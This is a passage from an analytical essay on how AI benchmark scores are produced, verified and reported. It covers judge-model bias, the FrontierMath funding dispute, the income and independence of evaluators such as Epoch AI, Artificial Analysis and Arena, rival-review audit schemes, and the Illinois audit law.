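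This reduces the effect of favouritism but doesn't let the other judges outvote a biased one. Suppose each judge passes 4% of bad work, but 10% if the work comes from its own company's model. With one judge per decision, bad work from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model would pass 6% of the time on average. Bad work from a company with no judge on the panel, such as xAI or DeepSeek, would pass 4% of the time. If all three judges voted and their mistakes were independent, the rates would fall to 0.9% and 0.5%. Judges often make the same mistakes, so voting would help less, and it would cost three times as much. Artificial Analysis does use a three-judge majority for MLCR-AA, one of the tests outside its index.

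In four other tests, which make up 45% of the index, the only judge models are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, they mostly decide whether an answer matches the official one, which leaves little room for favouritism. There is more room on GDP.pdf and in parts of FrontierCode, where they decide whether the work meets written criteria. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis doesn't tell the judge which model wrote the answer, though a model might recognise its own style.

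### Publishing the result and correcting it

An evaluator that publishes only interesting or flattering results has the same problem as a drug company that doesn't publish its failed trials. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results at all six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, a result that a developer would have had little reason to mention.

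ARC Prize also puts the cost next to each score, since a system can sometimes score higher by using more computation. With the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning effort as at maximum effort, even though it scored much higher at maximum effort. Someone who saw only the scores might have chosen a lower setting to save money.

The testing code is public too, so a developer that disputes a result can check the code for faults. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, also released the code and results for its *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), which ran 11 models on 16 benchmarks.

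A proper check requires more than average scores. The International Network advises evaluators to keep every input and output, the judges' decisions, and the exact version of the model and the code. These records let an evaluator correct the marking later without paying to run the models again. For example, Artificial Analysis used to stop programs in SciCode, a scientific coding test, after 60 seconds, so correct but slow code failed. In September 2026 it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test. It also regraded every model after the November change to CritPt.

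Readers can use version numbers to see which scores such a correction affects. Under the network's suggested scheme, the first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second when the evaluator adds or adjusts something, and the third when it fixes a bug. Artificial Analysis roughly follows this pattern, so a reader can guess that the move from 5.0 to 5.0.1 was a bug fix and the move from 4.3.2 to 5.0 was a redesign.

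Ratings based on comparisons between models can change when a new model is added, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index. This keeps old scores stable, but a model whose first comparisons rated it too low by chance may keep that low rating until the next revision.

### Do any standards require this?

Several official bodies have published guidance on evaluation, mostly in 2026, and nearly all of it is voluntary:

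- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft known as AI 800-2, which it released for comment in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for developers as well as outside testers.
- The International Network's guide, from July, builds on that draft. It asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded, which would expose a best-of-N score. But it leaves out tests of AI agents, where the choice of harness matters most, and refers readers elsewhere for those.
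- *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another NIST draft, describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to design an assessment around their own needs. It may suit a company choosing a system for a particular job better than a public index would.
- *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact configuration of the system, and the uncertainty and limitations. It also tells them to withhold details that could help someone misuse a system or undermine the test. The list doesn't specifically mention the number of runs.

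A voluntary standard can still be useful if developers claim to follow it. In a separate draft on AI documentation, NIST explains that the word "shall" doesn't create a legal duty, but a claim to conform is valid only if the document meets every requirement. A reader could hold a developer to that claim more easily than to a vague promise of rigorous testing.

The European Union has binding rules, but their purpose is to identify dangers. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised protocols. Raza and colleagues explain that this category covers models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and any others that the European Commission designates. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The International Network notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible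 and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test and carries over to real conditions. None of the documents above obliges a company to say how many runs produced the composite score in its launch post.

### When the developer runs the test and others check it

Outsiders can check a score without running every test themselves. Computer companies have used this approach since the late 1980s, when they founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to set rules for testing database systems. A company tests its own system, but a certified auditor generally has to approve the result before publication. The company must also publish a full report on the system's configuration and price, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result.

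MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast hardware can train and run AI models, relies more on rivals to check scores. Companies run the tests themselves and submit their code and logs, which the other participants review before the results are published. In the "closed" division, everyone must use the same AI model so that the results compare the hardware, while the "open" division allows more freedom. Rivals make good reviewers because they know the tricks and have a reason to look for them. But they also share some interests, so they may all accept a rule that makes the whole industry look good.

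Both schemes mainly measure speed, which is easier to define than intelligence, but similar arrangements exist for AI capabilities. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis runs the models and sends their answers to the benchmark's official grading server. A developer could in principle do the same without seeing the answer key. The server would have to limit the number of submissions, because otherwise a developer could work out the answers by changing one at a time and watching the score.

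ARC Prize has also checked a result from an outside company, Poetiq, which built a harness that makes a model repeatedly improve its answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and published the code. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that ARC Prize verified the result with Gemini 3 Pro, which rose from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task. Poetiq also reported similar gains for Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. ARC Prize attributes that claim to the company, so readers can tell which result was verified and which was self-reported.

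Raza and colleagues propose a more formal system. Developers would submit an evidence package with each set of results, including the original scores, settings, random seeds (numbers that let someone repeat a random process), confidence intervals and contamination checks. Independent evaluators would review each package, re-run 2% of all submissions and flag any result that differed from the original by more than the reported confidence interval. A governing body would settle disputes and record the outcomes. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

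The 2% figure looks too low, because Raza and colleagues also want the sample to include every organisation at least once per cycle. That would require organisations to submit an average of at least 50 sets of results each. If 20 developers submitted five sets each, a 2% sample would be only two re-runs. Checking one set from each developer would take 20 re-runs, or 20% of the total, and if one of a developer's five sets were inflated, there would still be an 80% chance that a random check would miss it.

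The confidence interval is also a lenient limit when a test has few questions. With an interval of 5 points in either direction, as on GPQA Diamond, a score that is 3 points too high would usually pass. Re-running the test with the developer's own settings would catch invented results and very lucky ones, and the risk of a re-run might discourage developers from submitting them. It wouldn't reveal a badly chosen harness or a model that had trained on similar questions. To find those problems, a reviewer would have to read the evidence package and ask why the developer chose those tests and settings.

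## How independent are the independent evaluators?

An outside evaluator is most useful when it is free to publish a score that a developer dislikes. But many evaluators earn part of their income from the companies they rank, and all of them need access to those companies' models. Some also use the developers' own scores. Even a fully independent evaluator has to choose tests, harnesses and judges, and may choose badly.

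### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Epoch AI announced its mathematics test FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't disclose OpenAI's funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score on the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name the company publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only in time for the o3 announcement.

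OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has all the problem statements, and the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study the problems and most of the solutions, while its rivals could not.

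Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. In the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that most contributors seemed to expect the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch AI running the test. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admits it should have been more open with them.

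Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. He also pointed to the held-out set as an independent check, although Epoch AI's clarification describes that set as still unfinished. OpenAI staff denied using the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders can't verify this.

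The held-out set is a real safeguard, but a weak one. Suppose a model honestly solves 25% of the problems. The standard error is about 6 points on the 50 held-out problems and 3 points on the other 250. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250}} \approx 0.067,$$

so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points to be significantly different. Training on the solutions could add several points to the overall score without showing up in this comparison. OpenAI also has the statements of the held-out problems, so its staff or a stronger model could work out the answers. That would have been hard in early 2025, but GPT-6 Astra can now solve almost all of the hardest problems.

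OpenAI's money doesn't seem to have made Epoch AI lenient, since it published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI's headline figure. The bigger problem was that OpenAI had access to the answers and its rivals didn't. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledges that this has "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Sevilla promised that Epoch AI would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and name the funders when it released them. Epoch AI still discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.

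### Income from the companies being ranked

Three organisations that rank AI models get money from AI companies in different ways:

| Evaluator | Main known income | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donations | Research, benchmarks and model evaluations |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private benchmarking | Private benchmarking |
| Arena | Paid evaluations | The same paid evaluations |

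Epoch AI discloses the most. Its *Funders* lists about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, or about 96% of the total value of donations with a stated amount. It also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but doesn't give the amounts. The projects include a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI, and model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. When deciding whether to accept a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

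Working for several rivals offers some protection against bias, since favouring one would annoy the others. It doesn't protect against a bias they would all welcome, such as making AI progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which could rise if AI looked more impressive. It says the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio and the gains pay for its research. There is no evidence that either interest has changed a score, and Epoch AI discloses both, so readers can look for an effect.

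Google DeepMind also funded the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and members of DeepMind's safety team helped write it. Epoch AI says the index is an independent product over which it has full rights. The index ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, which is only weak evidence of neutrality because a biased method could help Google's models without putting one of them first. The public code is better protection against bias because critics can inspect the method and test whether different benchmarks would change the ranking.

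Artificial Analysis has two main groups of customers, its founders said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Businesses subscribe to its reports on choosing and using AI, and companies that build AI pay it for private benchmarking. Its public benchmarking is separate, and "no one pays to be on the website". So a developer can't buy a place in the ranking, but it can be a customer of the company that ranks it. When the interviewer asked whether developers give Artificial Analysis discounts on its testing, the only answer in the transcript was that "there is a mix".

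The interviewer, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, wasn't neutral either, since Artificial Analysis lists him among its backers. Another backer, Nat Friedman, also funded the pilot version of FrontierMath, so two evaluators that readers might treat as unrelated have both received money from him. That doesn't make their results wrong, but their funding is slightly less separate than it appears.

Arena depends on its customers more directly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, eight months after launch. AI developers and other businesses buy detailed analyses based on Arena users' judgements. Arena needs the public to trust its rankings, since the service would be worth much less if people thought developers could buy a better rating. But large developers might object to stricter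 rules, such as the limit on private model variants that Singh and colleagues proposed, and Arena now has more to lose by upsetting them.

### Access to models and questions

To publish a score on launch day, an evaluator needs access to the model before its public release. The developer usually provides a private endpoint, a connection through which the evaluator sends questions and receives answers. The evaluator can't see what is running at the other end. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, accepts that it could be a different model from the one customers get.

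Hill-Smith's company therefore has what it calls a mystery shopper policy. It opens accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeats its tests on the public service. The developers know about the policy, and he says none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

This is a sensible check, but it has limits. It can happen only after the model's release, by which time many people will have seen the launch-day score. It also can't detect small differences. The founders aimed for an index score accurate to within one point either way, at 95% confidence. If the private and public runs are each that accurate, the margin of error on the difference between them is

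$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

The private version would have to score about two points higher than the public one to have an 80% chance of being caught. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that. A developer could also recognise questions from a public test even if they came from an anonymous account.

Private questions create a second problem, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. The evaluator can withhold the answers and ask the developer not to store or train on the questions, but it usually can't inspect the server logs to check compliance. The contractor who criticised FrontierMath thought it quite unlikely that companies would take questions from their logs. That may be right, but it depends on the companies' restraint. OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems was only verbal, although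 the written contract protected its ownership.

An evaluator also needs the right to publish what it finds. Epoch AI kept that right for FrontierMath, even though OpenAI paid for the problems. But early access to a model may come with a non-disclosure agreement. In June 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI was considering testing models before release but worried that such agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

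If five outside evaluators test an unreleased model and the developer lets only the one with the highest score publish, the public sees a best-of-five result, even though all five ran their tests honestly. A fair agreement could delay publication until launch day and protect the test questions and trade secrets, but it shouldn't let the developer decide whether a score is published.

### Developers' scores in Epoch AI's index

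Epoch AI's index includes developer-reported scores for some older benchmarks. Epoch AI added these benchmarks because a wider range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise. It relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards to dilute any cherry-picking.

Dilution fails in several situations:

- **Few outside results exist.** This is most likely for older models, because developers may have retired them before anyone else ran the tests.
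- **A leaderboard relies on voluntary entries.** If developers choose when to enter, they can stay away when they expect to do badly.
- **The developer trained for the test.** Epoch AI could run the test perfectly and still get an inflated score. It mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

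One inflated score can also affect the estimated abilities of other companies' models, because Epoch AI estimates all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together. Suppose models X and Y would both honestly score 50% on a benchmark, but X's developer reports 60%. The higher score can raise X's estimated ability, lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, or do some of each. If the estimated difficulty falls, Y's estimated ability falls as well, because its 50% now counts as a score on an easier benchmark. This effect should be tiny on a benchmark that dozens of models have taken, but it could matter on one with only a few results.

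Including developers' scores probably distorts Epoch AI's index only slightly. Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond were at most slightly too high, and older benchmarks tend to be question-and-answer tests like that one. Epoch AI could check this by recalculating the index without the developers' scores and publishing both rankings. If no model's score changed by more than its margin of error, readers could ignore the effect.

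### When two evaluators disagree

Even an evaluator with no financial ties has to decide what to measure. Artificial Analysis now designs part of its Intelligence Index itself. Its AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience tests each make up 15% of the index, and it runs AA-Briefcase in its own harness, Stirrup. Artificial Analysis has no AI model to promote, so it lacks a developer's main motive for tilting the result, but it has much the same freedom to do so.

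Artificial Analysis's choices can affect what developers build. In the January interview, its founders discussed why Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than earlier Gemini models but was no better at declining to answer the ones it would get wrong. One founder said, "You can partially blame us on how we define intelligence", because Artificial Analysis hadn't previously counted hallucinations against a model. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so models no longer gained by guessing. This was a good change, but the evaluator was still deciding what intelligence should include.

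Evaluators also invite companies to help shape their tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well AI agents find and fix security flaws (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It combines three benchmarks that partners contributed or that were already open. NVIDIA and IBM, which both develop AI models, are among the launch partners of the alliance behind the index. Their engineers probably know a lot about defending computer systems, but a company that helps shape a test may also know better than its rivals how to prepare for it.

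When evaluators disagree, readers can find out why if both publish their component scores and weights. Suppose evaluators P and Q both test the same system on coding and mathematics:

| Evaluator | Coding score | Coding weight | Mathematics score | Mathematics weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 50% | 90 | 50% | 75 |
| Q | 50 | 75% | 90 | 25% | 60 |

If P's scores and weights are $x_i$ and $w_i$, and Q's are $y_i$ and $v_i$, the difference between the totals is

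$$I_P - I_Q = \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i - v_i)\,x_i}_{\text{weights: } 7.5} + \underbrace{\sum_i v_i\,(x_i - y_i)}_{\text{scores: } 7.5} = 15.$$

Half of the 15-point gap comes from the weights, and readers can decide for themselves how much coding should count. The other half comes from the coding scores, so the next step is to compare the two harnesses, time limits and graders. (Starting from Q's scores instead would attribute 10 points to the weights and 5 to the coding scores, but the causes would be the same.)

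This kind of investigation is possible with real indices. For example, the specialised scores helped explain why Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis disagreed about GPT-6 Astra.

If Q kept its method secret, readers would have only the two totals and couldn't tell whether the 15-point gap came from the weights, the harness, a lenient judge, a different version of the system or a mistake in the arithmetic. An outsider who got a much lower score for Dropstone than the published one would have the same problem, because Blankline could say that the tasks or settings were different. Developers can dismiss any unwelcome result this way unless they publish their method, in which case they have to point to a specific difference.

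Agreement between two evaluators is much stronger evidence when their indices use different tests. If the indices share a benchmark that has leaked, both may overrate the same model.

### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires annual audits from January 2028. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

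The audits cover safety duties, not the scores developers publish when they launch a model. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act, but even that scope wouldn't include a general intelligence score.

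Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such risks include expert-level help with biological weapons, and cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor might therefore ask how a developer tests hacking skill, but would have no reason to ask why it reported the best of five runs on a composite index. The auditor's report must assess compliance and internal controls, but it doesn't have to include new test results.

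The European Union's code of practice also focuses on systemic risks, so a developer's general capability score matters only if it bears on one of them.

The Illinois rules on independence are stricter than the usual practice in AI benchmarking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, and the auditor must report any conflicts of interest among its staff. An organisation that holds AI stocks, as Epoch AI does, might have to sell any shares it has in a developer before auditing it. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical expertise and AI safety researchers may not be independent enough.

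The rules on publication are weaker. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, but it may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Within those limits, the developer decides how much of the criticism the public can read. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

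Index publishers could adopt the stronger parts of these rules voluntarily. They could state how much each ranked developer pays them, refuse payments that depend on a result, disclose any stakes their investors and staff hold in those developers, and publish the terms on which they get early access. None of this would require them to give up their paying customers or reveal private test questions.
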